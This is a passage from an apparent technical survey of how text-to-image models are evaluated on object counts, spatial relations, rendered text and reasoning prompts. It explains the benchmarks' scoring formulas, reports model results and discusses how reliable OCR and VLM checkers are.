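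More training data doesn't seem to be enough to make models accurate at larger counts. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with 2.5 to 12 billion parameters, on up to 500,000 synthetic images of 1 to 50 objects with exact counts. Exact accuracy stayed below 23%. The largest model's mean error fell from 13.8 to 4.3 objects with the first 1,000 images, but was still 4.5 with 500,000. Because the experiment fine-tuned models that were already trained, it doesn't show what the same data would do in training from scratch.

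Crowding may also cause errors. Wadhwa and colleagues model a picture as M regions, each with room for one visible object. If n objects land in regions at random, some share a region and merge, and on average about n(n − 1)/(2M) go missing, provided n is small compared with M. With 100 regions, a picture would lose about 0.4 of ten objects on average, and about seven of forty. Grid prompts scored higher than the other guided layouts, as the model predicts, but grids might help for other reasons, such as simpler backgrounds. Merging also can't explain surplus objects, DALL-E 3's main error.

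The most direct experimental evidence is for the role of the starting noise, though researchers disagree about what the noise controls. Zhao and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model on 100 noise patterns, pairing each with 3,000 prompts. Many patterns tended to produce a particular number of objects, such as 23 or 40, even when the prompt asked for a different number. Building a suitable layout into the noise during both training and generation raised exact accuracy from 20.0% to 85.3%.

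Yue and Vance, by contrast, tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without fine-tuning. Above ten objects, reusing the same noise preserved the layout but not the count. Changing the number in the prompt altered the count about as much as a new seed did, and in no consistent direction. Replacing only the fine detail of the noise preserved the layout equally well and, by human count, changed the number of objects about two-thirds as much as changing the prompt did.

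Signals inside a model may offer another way to correct its counts. Boo, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *CountSteer* that these signals differ between images with right and wrong counts, but steering them during generation improved accuracy by only about 4%. Supplying a layout worked much better in Yue and Vance's experiments. When they started Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from a noisy grid containing the right number of objects, people found the requested number in 59% of images, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. The model can draw large groups of objects, but it doesn't reliably arrange the right number when the prompt asks for many.

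## Spatial relations and layout

GenEval and T2I-CompBench judge relations such as "left of" from bounding boxes, as does an older benchmark, VISOR, which Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*. VISOR combines every pair of COCO's 80 object classes with four relations (left, right, above and below) in both orders, giving 25,280 prompts such as "A donut above an airplane".

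The model generates four images per prompt, and a detector, OWL-ViT, looks for both objects. A program then compares the centres of their boxes, measuring height from the top of the image:

A is left of B if x_A < x_B

A is above B if y_A < y_B

"Right" and "below" reverse the signs. There is no margin, so one pixel can decide the result.

### Missing objects and misplaced objects

VISOR separates two abilities. Object accuracy is the share of images that contain both objects. The main score, also called VISOR, is the share that contain both objects in the stated relation. Dividing the main score by object accuracy gives the conditional score, which is the chance that the relation holds when both objects are present. These invented results for 100 images show why it matters:

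| | Both objects present | Relation also correct | VISOR | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 40 | 36 | 36% | 90% |

Model A has the higher VISOR score, but it may be placing objects without regard to the relation in the prompt. Such a model would still be right about half the time, because one object's centre is nearly always to the left of the other's. Model B places objects well but often leaves one out.

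Gokhale and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. The last two columns give the share of prompts with at least one correct image and the share with all four correct.

| Model | Object accuracy | VISOR | Conditional score | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 18.5% | 12.2% | 65.9% | 33.5% | 0.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.8% | 30.3% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 4.7% |
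| DALL-E 2 | 63.9% | 37.9% | 59.3% | 73.6% | 7.5% |

DALL-E 2 had the best VISOR score because it drew both objects most often. All ten models in the study had conditional scores, which count only images containing both objects, between 59% and 66%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. CogView2 had the highest conditional score, but its lead is uncertain because the score covers only the 18% of its images that contained both objects, and those may come from easier prompts.

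The stricter scores, which cover several images per prompt, suit different uses. A designer who can choose among four images needs only one to be correct, while an automated system may need all four to be. If each DALL-E 2 image had the same independent chance of being correct, 85% of prompts would have at least one correct image and 2% would have four. The actual figures were 74% and 7.5%, so some prompts were much easier than others. This may be partly because models did better on pairs of objects that often appear together in COCO photographs.

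Human annotators agreed with VISOR's result on 77% to 89% of images, depending on the model. CLIPScore was not a suitable replacement for VISOR because changing "left" to "right" in the prompt changed the score by less than 0.002 on average.

Researchers still use VISOR to test methods for improving placement, such as *InfSplign* (2025). *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) added a loss for spatial relations to Stable Diffusion XL, which raised its VISOR score on "left" prompts from 43% to 77%. Object accuracy rose from 63% to 78%, while the conditional score, which counts only images that contain both objects, rose from 69% to 99%, so better placement accounts for most of the gain.

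### Where box geometry fails

VISOR, GenEval and T2I-CompBench can score the same spatial layout differently. Suppose a table's bounding box is 400 pixels wide and 300 high, and a suitcase under the middle of the table has a box 150 pixels wide and 220 high. The bottom edges of the boxes line up, so the suitcase's centre is 40 pixels lower than the table's. VISOR accepts this as "below". GenEval rejects it because the centres must be more than 0.1 × (300 + 220) = 52 pixels apart vertically. T2I-CompBench also rejects it because the overlap is 28% of the total area the boxes cover, above the 10% limit.

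Loosening the rules would not solve the problem, because a flat box contains no information about depth. If the suitcase stood in front of the table, the boxes could look much the same. Rules based on boxes also have trouble telling "on" from "above", as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpatialReward*. A lamp's centre is higher than the table's whether the lamp stands on the table or hangs over it.

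"Left" can also mean either the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who faces the viewer with chopsticks in his left hand. His left hand is on the right side of the picture, but the image model put the chopsticks on the left. A rule that compares horizontal positions in the picture would mark this image as correct.

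### Reconstructing the scene in three dimensions

*GenSpace* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates depth and each object's pose (its position and orientation) before judging an image. The benchmark has 1,800 text-to-image prompts, 200 for each of nine aspects. It uses 50 kinds of object with a recognisable front, such as cars, people and chairs. The prompts come from templates, which a language model rewords to sound natural.

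Three of the aspects concern relations, each in a different frame of reference:

- **Egocentric** relations use the camera's viewpoint, as in "from the camera's perspective, the dog is to the left of the car".
- **Allocentric** relations use an object's viewpoint, so the dog must be on the car's own left.
- **Intrinsic** relations need no outside viewpoint, as in "side by side" or "back to back".

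The other six cover the orientation of objects, the direction of the camera, and sizes and distances in metres.

The checker first finds and segments the objects, and an image with a missing object scores 0. Other models estimate depth, camera properties and each object's orientation, and a program combines these into a 3D reconstruction. An orientation within 30° of the target scores 100, and the score falls linearly to 0 at 45°. A distance within 33% of the target scores 100, and the score drops to 0 at 44%. Relations score either 100 or 0. If a prompt has several conditions, the program multiplies their scores.

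To validate the checker, three people labelled 900 generated or edited images as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The checker matched their labels 76.2% of the time on average, while the best of five VLMs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched 56.8%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the VLMs because they gave scores from 0 to 100, and any score between the two ends, even 95, counted as "partially correct".

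VLMs have also improved since that test. According to *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0 on 2D spatial reasoning, compared with 95.8 for people, and approaches human performance in 3D. These tests measure general visual understanding rather than the ability to judge generated images, but the 2025 comparison is probably a poor guide to current judges.

The table gives average scores for four of the nine image models, with the checker's human agreement for each aspect in per cent.

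| Aspect | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 | GPT-4o | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object orientation | 22.1 | 31.1 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 86 |
| Camera direction, one object | 31.1 | 40.4 | 53.8 | 59.4 | 87 |
| Camera direction, two objects | 3.4 | 12.3 | 13.7 | 25.0 | 86 |
| Egocentric relation | 52.3 | 63.4 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 96 |
| Allocentric relation | 9.8 | 13.2 | 18.6 | 21.2 | 73 |
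| Intrinsic relation | 12.0 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 19.1 | 56 |
| Relative size | 25.0 | 29.2 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 65 |
| Distance between objects | 34.4 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 71 |
| Camera distance | 31.1 | 32.0 | 26.1 | 35.2 | 66 |

GPT-4o was almost perfect on egocentric relations but scored only 21.2 on allocentric ones. It tended to draw objects facing the viewer but place them according to the picture's left and right, which reversed the requested relation. The low intrinsic scores are harder to interpret because the checker agreed with people only 56% of the time.

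The measurements in the prompts seem to have little effect on the images. The prompts specify gaps of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres between objects, each equally often. A model that always left a gap of 1.5 metres would be within 33% of the target on half the prompts and score 50, which is higher than GPT-4o's score.

Prompt wording also affects accuracy. GPT-4o confused the "right view" and "left view" of an object, but made far fewer mistakes when the prompt stated which way the object should face in the picture. As in GIR-Bench's ordering puzzles, part of the difficulty is working out the layout before drawing it.

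### Ten spatial questions about one image

GenSpace's prompts involve one or two objects. *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces SpatialGenEval, which covers ten spatial aspects in each of its 1,230 prompts. The prompts are about 60 words long and span 25 kinds of scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and people corrected awkward or impossible ones. A prompt in this style might describe two squirrels facing each other, an owl partly hidden by its tree hole and an oak much taller than a nearby log.

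Each prompt has ten multiple-choice questions, one per aspect. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the image and the questions but not the prompt. It chooses from four descriptions or "None" if no description fits. It answers each question five times, and the image gets credit only if at least four of the five answers are right.

The 23 image models range from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Seedream 4.0, which had the highest overall score, 62.7%. Qwen-Image was the best open model at 60.6%. The table shows percentage accuracy by aspect.

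| Aspect | What the question covers | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Qwen-Image | Seedream 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | all named objects present | 8.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Attribute | colours, shapes and materials on the right objects | 33.7 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
| Position | place in the picture or relative to something | 19.5 | 55.6 | 57.2 |
| Orientation | direction an object faces | 29.2 | 56.7 | 58.9 |
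| Layout | arrangement of a group, such as a row or circle | 38.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| Comparison | relative size, length or quantity | 12.8 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| Proximity | touching, closest to, far from | 37.7 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| Occlusion | one object partly hiding another | 15.6 | 30.8 | 33.8 |
| Motion | an action in progress | 42.0 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
| Causality | a visible cause and its effect | 47.6 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

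Comparison and occlusion were the two hardest aspects for 20 of the 23 models. Wang and colleagues describe such scores as close to the 20% expected from random guessing, which is misleading because a judge that guessed each answer independently would get four out of five right less than 1% of the time. Scores can also fall well below 20%, as Stable Diffusion 1.5's 8.5% for objects shows.

The high scores for motion and causality may also be misleading. Stable Diffusion 1.5 rarely drew all the objects but got credit on nearly half of the causality questions. Some of those questions may concern only the objects it did draw, and for others the judge may have picked the most plausible description without relying much on the picture.

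For the human comparison, five people answered the questions for 200 images from Qwen-Image. The judge's balanced accuracy, which gives each class of answer equal weight, was 80.4% overall, 87.0% for objects and attributes, and 73.3% for comparison, proximity and occlusion. Judge errors may therefore account for part of the low scores on comparison and occlusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher as a judge, at 84.2% overall. Because the images came from only one model, the comparison can't show whether the judge treats different models equally.

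### Orientation, depth and the position of text

SpatRelBench, from Zhou and colleagues, has about 2,000 prompts and a much larger vocabulary than COCO's 80 classes. It tests complex relations between several objects, orientation, 3D relations, and the position and number of written texts. Specialised models check each requirement, and the score is the share of requirements the image meets. The checks determine which way an object faces, which objects are nearer, and, using OCR, whether text is in the right place relative to an object.

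Suppose a prompt asks for "OPEN" on a shop sign. Correct spelling isn't enough, because the word could appear on the door. SpatialReward, a training signal from the same paper, measures placement as the share of the text's box that lies inside the object's box:

placement = area(text ∩ object) / area(text)

If three-quarters of the word's box lies inside the sign's box, the score is 0.75. The overlap is divided by the area of the word's box, so a small word on a large sign can still score 1.

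| Test | GPT Image 1 | Seedream 3.0 | Qwen-Image | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex relations | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Orientation | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3D relations | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Text position | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Number of texts | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Surprisingly, Qwen-Image scores well below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text position, although it scores 0.76 on GenEval's position task and the older model scores 0.28. Orientation scores are also far lower than in GenSpace, where several models exceeded 50 out of 100. GenSpace restricts its prompts to objects with a clear front, while SpatRelBench covers many more kinds of object, so orientation may be harder both to draw and to check.

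### When boxes are part of the input

Layout-guided models receive a set of labelled boxes along with the prompt. The user might draw a rectangle in the lower left and label it "dog". This removes the ambiguity of "left" and lets a benchmark measure how closely the drawn object matches the requested position and size. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), where B is the requested box and D is the detected one:

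IoU = area(B ∩ D) / area(B ∪ D)

If the requested box is 200 pixels square and an object of the same size appears 50 pixels too far right, the boxes share 30,000 pixels and together cover 50,000, so the IoU is 0.6. An object of the right size on the correct side of the picture still scores 0 if it doesn't overlap the requested box.

*Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation* (Parolari, Faccioli and Ballan, 2026) uses two sets of prompts with boxes. C-Bench has 3,328 generated examples that isolate difficulties such as small boxes, overlapping boxes and colour binding. O-Bench has 3,319 captions of real photographs, with boxes that people drew around the objects.

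A detector supplies the most confident box for each object. The layout score is the area under the curve of accuracy at IoU thresholds from 0 to 1, which comes close to the average IoU. TIFA supplies a separate text score, and the harmonic mean combines the two:

unified score = 2 × text × layout / (text + layout)

A model that scores 0.8 for text and 0.2 for layout gets 0.32 overall, compared with 0.5 under an ordinary average, so good objects in the wrong places score low.

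Parolari and colleagues tested six models on about 319,000 images. MIGC, a model trained with layouts, scored highest, with 0.71 on C-Bench and 0.75 on O-Bench. Plain Stable Diffusion, which cannot use layouts, scored 0.25 and 0.45. Cross-Attention Guidance, which adds layout control to Stable Diffusion without further training, scored only 0.37 on C-Bench. These results fit the conclusion of an earlier benchmark, *7Bench* (2025), that fine-tuning is important for precise control.

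On C-Bench, most errors came from layout, not from missing or incorrect content, and every model did worse as the number of objects rose. Box size may explain part of that decline. According to the supplement by Parolari and colleagues, boxes are 150 to 500 pixels on a side for one object but 80 to 150 for four. A 25-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.85 for a box 300 pixels wide and to 0.60 for one 100 pixels wide, so the same placement error lowers the IoU more in a crowded layout. The models are based on older image generators, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

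### Which relations current models handle

The most direct recent evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who tested 22 models in 2026. They used 1,200 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair describe the same layout, one in the picture's frame of reference and the other in an object's own. An image passes only if the objects are in the right places and the reference object faces the right way. In a "chained" prompt, the model must work out the position and orientation of one object before placing another. The table gives the percentage of correct images.

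| Model | One relation, picture's frame | One relation, object's frame | Chained, picture's frame | Chained, object's frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 75.1 | 50.9 | 56.1 | 12.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 73.1 | 55.1 | 51.2 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 65.2 | 45.8 | 36.9 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 52.8 | 30.3 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 15.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The best models can usually place one object to the left or right of another, or in front of or behind it, when the prompt means left and right as the viewer sees them. GPT-4o already did so for nearly 95% of GenSpace's egocentric prompts, and the lower figures here also reflect errors in orientation. Placement is much less reliable in crowded scenes, and Seedream 4.0 scored 57% for it on SpatialGenEval. Scores are somewhat higher, around 70%, for arranging objects in a row or circle and for placing them close together.

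Models still struggle with spatial relations described from an object's own viewpoint. Seedream 5.0 gets a single such relation right about half the time, and no model in the study gets a quarter of the chained prompts right. Rewriting the prompt to state the object's position in the picture helps only a little, partly because the rewriting model can make the same mistake. Gu and colleagues used a VLM to accept a rewrite only when it improved the image, and average accuracy rose from 25.0% to 29.2%.

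Models from 2025 scored lowest, or nearly lowest, on relative size, partial occlusion and exact distances. The automatic checkers' agreement with people is also among the lowest on these relations, so it is unclear how much of the poor scores is due to the image models and how much to checker error.

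## Rendered text

Rendered text can be specified more precisely than counts or spatial relations. If a prompt asks for a bakery sign reading "Fresh Bread Daily", each letter is either right or wrong, whereas checking a count or a position can require deciding what counts as a cup or how far left an object must be. However, the checker may misread the sign.

### From picture to score

The prompt usually quotes the target text, although some reasoning benchmarks leave the model to work it out. OCR software or a VLM transcribes the text in the image. A program then compares the transcription with the target text after normalising both, for example by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation and repeated spaces.

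Most comparisons use the Levenshtein or edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Suppose the sign says "Fresh Bred Daily". One letter is missing, so the edit distance is 1. The target has three words and 17 characters, including spaces. The four common measures give very different results:

- **Exact match** requires identical strings, so the sign fails.
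- **Word accuracy** is the share of target words that appear correctly, here 2/3.
- **Character error rate** (CER) is the edit distance divided by the length of the target, 1/17 or about 0.06. It can exceed 1 if the image contains a lot of extra text.
- **Normalised edit distance** (NED) divides by the length of the longer string instead. Most papers subtract the result from 1 but keep the name, so a higher "distance" is better. The sign scores 1 − 1/17 = 0.94.

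The table shows how other transcriptions would score against "Fresh Bread Daily" without any normalisation.

| Transcription | Exact match | Word accuracy | Edit distance | CER | NED (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh Bred Daily | no | 2/3 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Fresh BreadDaily | no | 1/3 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Fresh Bread Daily Open | no | 3/3 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Daily Fresh Bread | no | 3/3 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
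| FRESH BREAD DAILY | no | 0/3 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The last two rows could come from correctly spelt signs, yet both have a much worse edit distance than the misspelt sign. In one, the program reading the sign started with the wrong line, and in the other, the sign is in capitals. Converting all text to lower case solves the problem with capitals, but it also hides real mistakes if the prompt specified a particular capitalisation. The missing space in the second row could also be a reading error, if the program joined two lines of the sign incorrectly.

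If an image contains all three requested words plus an extra "Open", the extra word doesn't lower word accuracy. To penalise surplus text, *Refining Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) also reports precision, the share of words in the image that were requested. Here precision is 3/4 and recall, the share of requested words that appear in the image, is 3/3. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.86.

### Short texts

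*AnyText* (Tuo, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark with 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese captions from collections of web images. The English texts average about four words. The model receives the caption and the position of each line of text, and the checker crops the image to that position before reading the line. Reading order and stray text elsewhere therefore don't affect the score.

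The main metric, sentence accuracy, requires an exact match for each line. Tuo and colleagues read the crops with DuGuangOCR because they had used a different OCR model, PP-OCRv3, to train their own image model, AnyText. Scoring with PP-OCRv3 as well would have favoured AnyText.

The best version of AnyText scored 72.4% in English and 69.2% in Chinese, compared with 59.2% and 6.1% for an earlier model, TextDiffuser. *Self-Prompting Diffusion Transformer for Open-Vocabulary Scene Text Editing via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports 88.6% and 82.5%. Its scores are for editing text in an existing picture, where the model can imitate the surrounding lettering, so they may overstate progress in generating text from scratch.

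MARIO-Eval, released with TextDiffuser, uses short texts, averaging about three words. According to *Type-R* (2024), it contains 5,414 prompts. A typical prompt is for a cover titled "Bad Times". The usual metrics are OCR accuracy and F1. Recent general-purpose models need harder tests than such short texts, although *TextDiffuser-RL* (2025) calls MARIO-Eval a critical standard for the field.

### Several texts in one picture

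*Investigating Text Insulation and Attention Mechanisms for Complex Visual Text Generation* (Tai, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced CVTG-2K, a benchmark for images with text in several places. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote its 2,000 prompts, each with two to five texts and about eight words in total. One prompt describes a travel brochure with a title, a destination, a package deal, a price and a contact line.

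PP-OCRv4 reads the whole image. The program converts the target to lower case, splits it into words and counts a word as correct if it appears anywhere in the transcription. This avoids problems with reading order, but a word on the wrong object still counts. A single "one" would count for both uses of the word in "buy one get one free", and unrequested gibberish does not lower the score. Half the prompts also specify the size, colour or font of the lettering, which neither word accuracy nor NED measures.

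Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a model available when the benchmark came out, has a word accuracy of 65.5%. By early 2026, Tai and colleagues listed two general models, Emu3.5 and GLM-Image, at about 91%. Their own version of Qwen-Image, which they trained with an OCR-based reward, reached 94.0%.

The number of texts in a picture has little effect on word accuracy. Qwen-Image scores 83.7% with two texts and 81.6% with five, according to *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026). But errors add up, as they do on GenEval 2. At Qwen-Image's average accuracy of 82.9% per word, only 22% of pictures with eight words would have every word correct if errors were independent.

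Tai and colleagues also made CVTG-Hard from the most difficult prompts and their Chinese translations, 400 in all. On the English half, Qwen-Image's word accuracy falls to 63.1% and GLM-Image's to 81.7%. Chinese has no spaces between words, so on the Chinese half the program scores whole texts rather than single words. It joins consecutive OCR lines before comparing them, so that a text isn't failed for running over two lines.

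### A combined score

*OneIG-Bench* (2025) covers several abilities and has 200 prompts for rendered text in English, with Chinese versions of each. A VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, transcribes the image. The score combines the average edit distance (ED), the completion rate (CR), which is the share of images with completely correct text, and word accuracy (WAC):

text score = 1 − min(φ, ED) × (1 − CR) × (1 − WAC) / φ

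The constant φ is 100 for English and 50 for Chinese. The formula multiplies the three shortfalls, so a good result on one measure can hide poor results on the others. Recraft V3, a commercial model, produced completely correct text for 5% of short prompts, 6% of medium ones and under 1% of long ones, but its text score was 0.795. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.629, although its text was completely correct for 43% of short prompts and 26% of medium ones. Its average edit distance on long prompts was 248, compared with 74 for Recraft, which outweighed its better results on shorter prompts.

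*OneIG-Bench* also counts a wrong capital letter as an error. GPT-4o rendered the text correctly for only 15% of the short prompts, compared with 70% for Seedream 3.0. The benchmark's developers attribute GPT-4o's weak results mainly to capitalisation, so users who care about the words but not their capitalisation might still prefer its images.

### Paragraphs

*X-Omni* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LongText-Bench because the texts in OneIG-Bench were fairly short. It has 160 prompts in English and 160 in Chinese, covering signboards, labelled objects, printed material, web pages, slides, posters, captions and dialogues. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, and people reviewed them and adjusted the lengths. The English texts mostly have 10 to 50 words. Half the Chinese prompts have texts of roughly 20 to 40 characters, and most of the others have more than 60.

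The model being tested generates four images per prompt, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribes them. Geng and colleagues replaced edit distance with text accuracy because the transcription may list the parts of a slide or poster in a different order from the prompt.

The table combines results from the benchmark papers with later ones from *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), *HiDream-O1-Image* and *WeLM-Image* (2026). GPT-4o's image generator is also known as GPT Image 1.

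| Model | OneIG-Bench English | OneIG-Bench Chinese | LongText-Bench English | LongText-Bench Chinese | CVTG-2K word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | 0.523 | – | 0.607 | 0.005 | 0.497 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.865 | 0.928 | 0.896 | 0.878 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.857 | 0.650 | 0.956 | 0.619 | 0.857 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.891 | 0.963 | 0.943 | 0.946 | 0.829 |
| GLM-Image | – | – | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.886 |
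| GPT Image 2 | – | – | 0.960 | 0.961 | – |
| HiDream-O1-Image | – | – | 0.979 | 0.978 | – |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | – | – | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.907 |

The largest improvement is in Chinese. GPT-4o scored 0.619 on the Chinese half of LongText-Bench in 2025, while several models in 2026 score above 0.96. The benchmark is now close to saturation, and small differences between the top models mean little. Scores for the same model also vary between papers. *WeLM-Image* gives Qwen-Image an average of 0.934 on LongText-Bench, about 0.01 below the average in *HiDream-O1-Image*. On CVTG-2K, GLM-Image's word accuracy is 0.886 in *WeLM-Image* and 0.912 in the comparison by Tai and colleagues.

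A model can score near 0.98 and still make mistakes in many images. The English texts average 27 words, so at 98% accuracy per word, about 42% of images would contain a mistake by the same calculation.

High text accuracy doesn't guarantee good lettering. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that the model's faster Turbo version produces visible artefacts in dense layouts but still scores well on LongText-Bench. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) therefore treats the benchmark as a test of transcription, not of the overall quality of pictures with text.

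### Single Chinese characters

ChineseWord, from *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, tests whether a model can render a single Chinese character per image, which separates knowledge of the character's shape from layout and sentence length. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, reports 8,105 prompts in three tiers of 3,500, 3,000 and 1,605 characters, from common to rare. A model's score is the share of characters it renders correctly. At release, Qwen-Image had the highest accuracy in all three tiers among the models compared.

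A VLM originally judged the images. LongCat-Image's developers later switched to PP-OCRv5 after finding that VLM judges fail on rare characters. Scores from the two checkers are not comparable, particularly in the rarest tier, where a low score could mean that the judge failed to recognize the characters or that the image model failed to draw them.

### When the reader is wrong

Some OCR errors lower a model's score. In *AMO Sampler* (2024), a study of text rendering, OCR tools missed artistic lettering that people could read easily, so the researchers also had people check images from 100 prompts. OCR tools can also miss small or curved lettering. These errors put models that draw decorative lettering at a disadvantage against models that use plain type.

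Researchers can estimate part of this error by testing the OCR reader on text they know is correct. *Brush Your Text* (2023) did this with plain renderings of the words, and warned that its OCR-based scores probably understated the accuracy of its model, Diff-Text. If the reader gets only 90% of plain renderings right, even a perfect image model would score about 90%. Plain renderings are easier to read than a neon sign, though, so this test doesn't capture the whole error.

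Other reading errors raise the score. Because a VLM has learned which words are likely, it may read "Fresh Bred Daily" as "Fresh Bread Daily", with no sign of the correction. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports such corrections in VLM transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents. One model, Qwen 3.6, corrected the Spanish misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. DocTR, a conventional OCR model, didn't appear to correct spelling, although it misread some words. In image generation, Liang and colleagues warn that VLM judges frequently accept wrong lettering, as VQAScore did in FineGRAIN.

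OCR matches human judgement better than VLMs do, at least older VLMs. *VISTAR* (2025) tested this with over 15,000 pairs of images. A script using PaddleOCR predicted which image people chose 82.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a VLM. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) found that PaddleOCR and DeepSeek-OCR produced consistent error rates, and concluded that the choice of OCR tool matters little, though the two tools could agree because they make the same mistakes.

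*TextVerifier* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of wrongly drawn characters in generated images. Human annotators checked 7,358 Chinese characters from 308 generated images and found errors in 642 of them, such as a missing stroke or a malformed component. People and software can often still recognise such a character, so the transcription matches the target even though the character is wrong. The text-recognition model PP-OCRv6 gave one clearly incorrect character a confidence above 0.99.

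The table shows how many of the 642 errors each checker found and how many of the 6,716 correct characters it wrongly flagged. TextPecker and TextVerifier are models built to detect faulty lettering.

| Checker | Errors found | Correct characters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv6, confidence below 0.90 | 223 (35%) | 140 |
| PP-OCRv6, best threshold | 400 (62%) | 479 |
| GPT-5.6 | 37 (6%) | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78 (12%) | 66 |
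| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 347 (54%) | 1,122 |
| TextPecker (Qwen3-VL version) | 491 (76%) | 531 |
| TextVerifier | 551 (86%) | 113 |

Even recent general-purpose VLMs either missed most of the errors or raised many false alarms. TextVerifier does better because it compares the crop with normal examples of the expected character. Its training data include pairs of images of the same character, one generated by an early version of an image model and the other by a later version, so it learned from realistic mistakes. But Chen and colleagues built both TextVerifier and the test, so other researchers may find a smaller advantage.

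Chen and colleagues applied TextVerifier to Qwen-Image's pictures for the Chinese part of OneIG-Bench, and it accepted 81.2% of the target characters. Qwen-Image's official text score on that part is 0.963. The two scores are on different scales, but TextVerifier wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of correct characters in its own test, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

Chen and colleagues argue that English is easier to check because a wrong letter usually changes the word. A model reading the text can still miss malformed letters if it recognises the intended word. *TextPecker* (2026) reports a "near-total failure" of leading multimodal and OCR models to detect structural faults in generated text.

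### Long documents, small type and other scripts

Developers now describe uses well beyond these tests. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) says the model can produce slides, posters and infographics from prompts of up to 1,000 tokens and can handle a wide range of languages. *HiDream-O1-Image* cites its largest model's LongText-Bench scores of 0.982 and 0.980 as progress in "ultra-long text rendering". But the English texts in that benchmark rarely exceed 50 words, and an infographic can easily contain several times that many.

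Completely correct text was rare on longer prompts in 2025. On OneIG-Bench prompts of more than 60 words, the best model, Seedream 3.0, got all the text right in 10.9% of images. Current models would probably do much better, but LongText-Bench can't show by how much because it reports average accuracy, not the share of images with perfect text. In 2026, Tai and colleagues found that leading commercial systems and their own model still couldn't reliably produce an image free of wrong or unrequested words in a single attempt.

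The effect of small type is harder to establish because these benchmarks report results by language, prompt length or number of texts, but not by letter size. Their results therefore can't separate the difficulty of small letters from that of long texts. *UltraText Bench* (2026) does score readability, layout, position and how well the text fits the scene separately from accuracy and completeness.

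The best evidence on less common scripts comes from tests of editing text in existing pictures. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) tests 12 systems on 3,600 tasks in 12 languages, using the same base picture for every language version of a task. All the systems did worse in some languages than in others, with the largest losses in Hebrew and Arabic and the smallest in Dutch and Spanish. Typical faults include missing diacritics, mixed scripts and right-to-left text in reverse order. Coarse text matching misses these errors, so the benchmark has a VLM trace the edited text, then judge it separately from the picture. Its ratings agreed well with those of native speakers (weighted kappa 0.76).

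## Prompts that require reasoning before drawing

In most tests of rendered text, the prompt quotes the words the image must show, but an implicit prompt can describe them instead. One prompt in GIR-Bench describes a 1988 Nike billboard with the brand's three-word slogan. Software can still check the image for "Just do it".

Automatic checking only works if the prompt has one correct answer and the answer is visible in the picture. Li and colleagues chose the tasks in GIR-Bench to meet both conditions. They left out open-ended questions about common sense or cause and effect, which usually need a VLM as the judge. They also left out prompts that a model could satisfy just by drawing the things named in them.

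### Puzzles with one answer

The text-to-image part of GIR-Bench has 300 prompts that test numerical reasoning, spatial layout and text rendering. In one of the numerical prompts, a group of four ducks and dogs has ten visible legs in total, so a correct image shows three ducks and one dog.

The detector counts the animals of each kind, and the image passes only if every count is right. An image of two ducks and two dogs fails because it has the right number of animals, four, but the wrong number of legs, twelve. There are only three ways to divide four animals between two kinds, so a model that ignored the leg count could still pass this prompt by chance about a third of the time.

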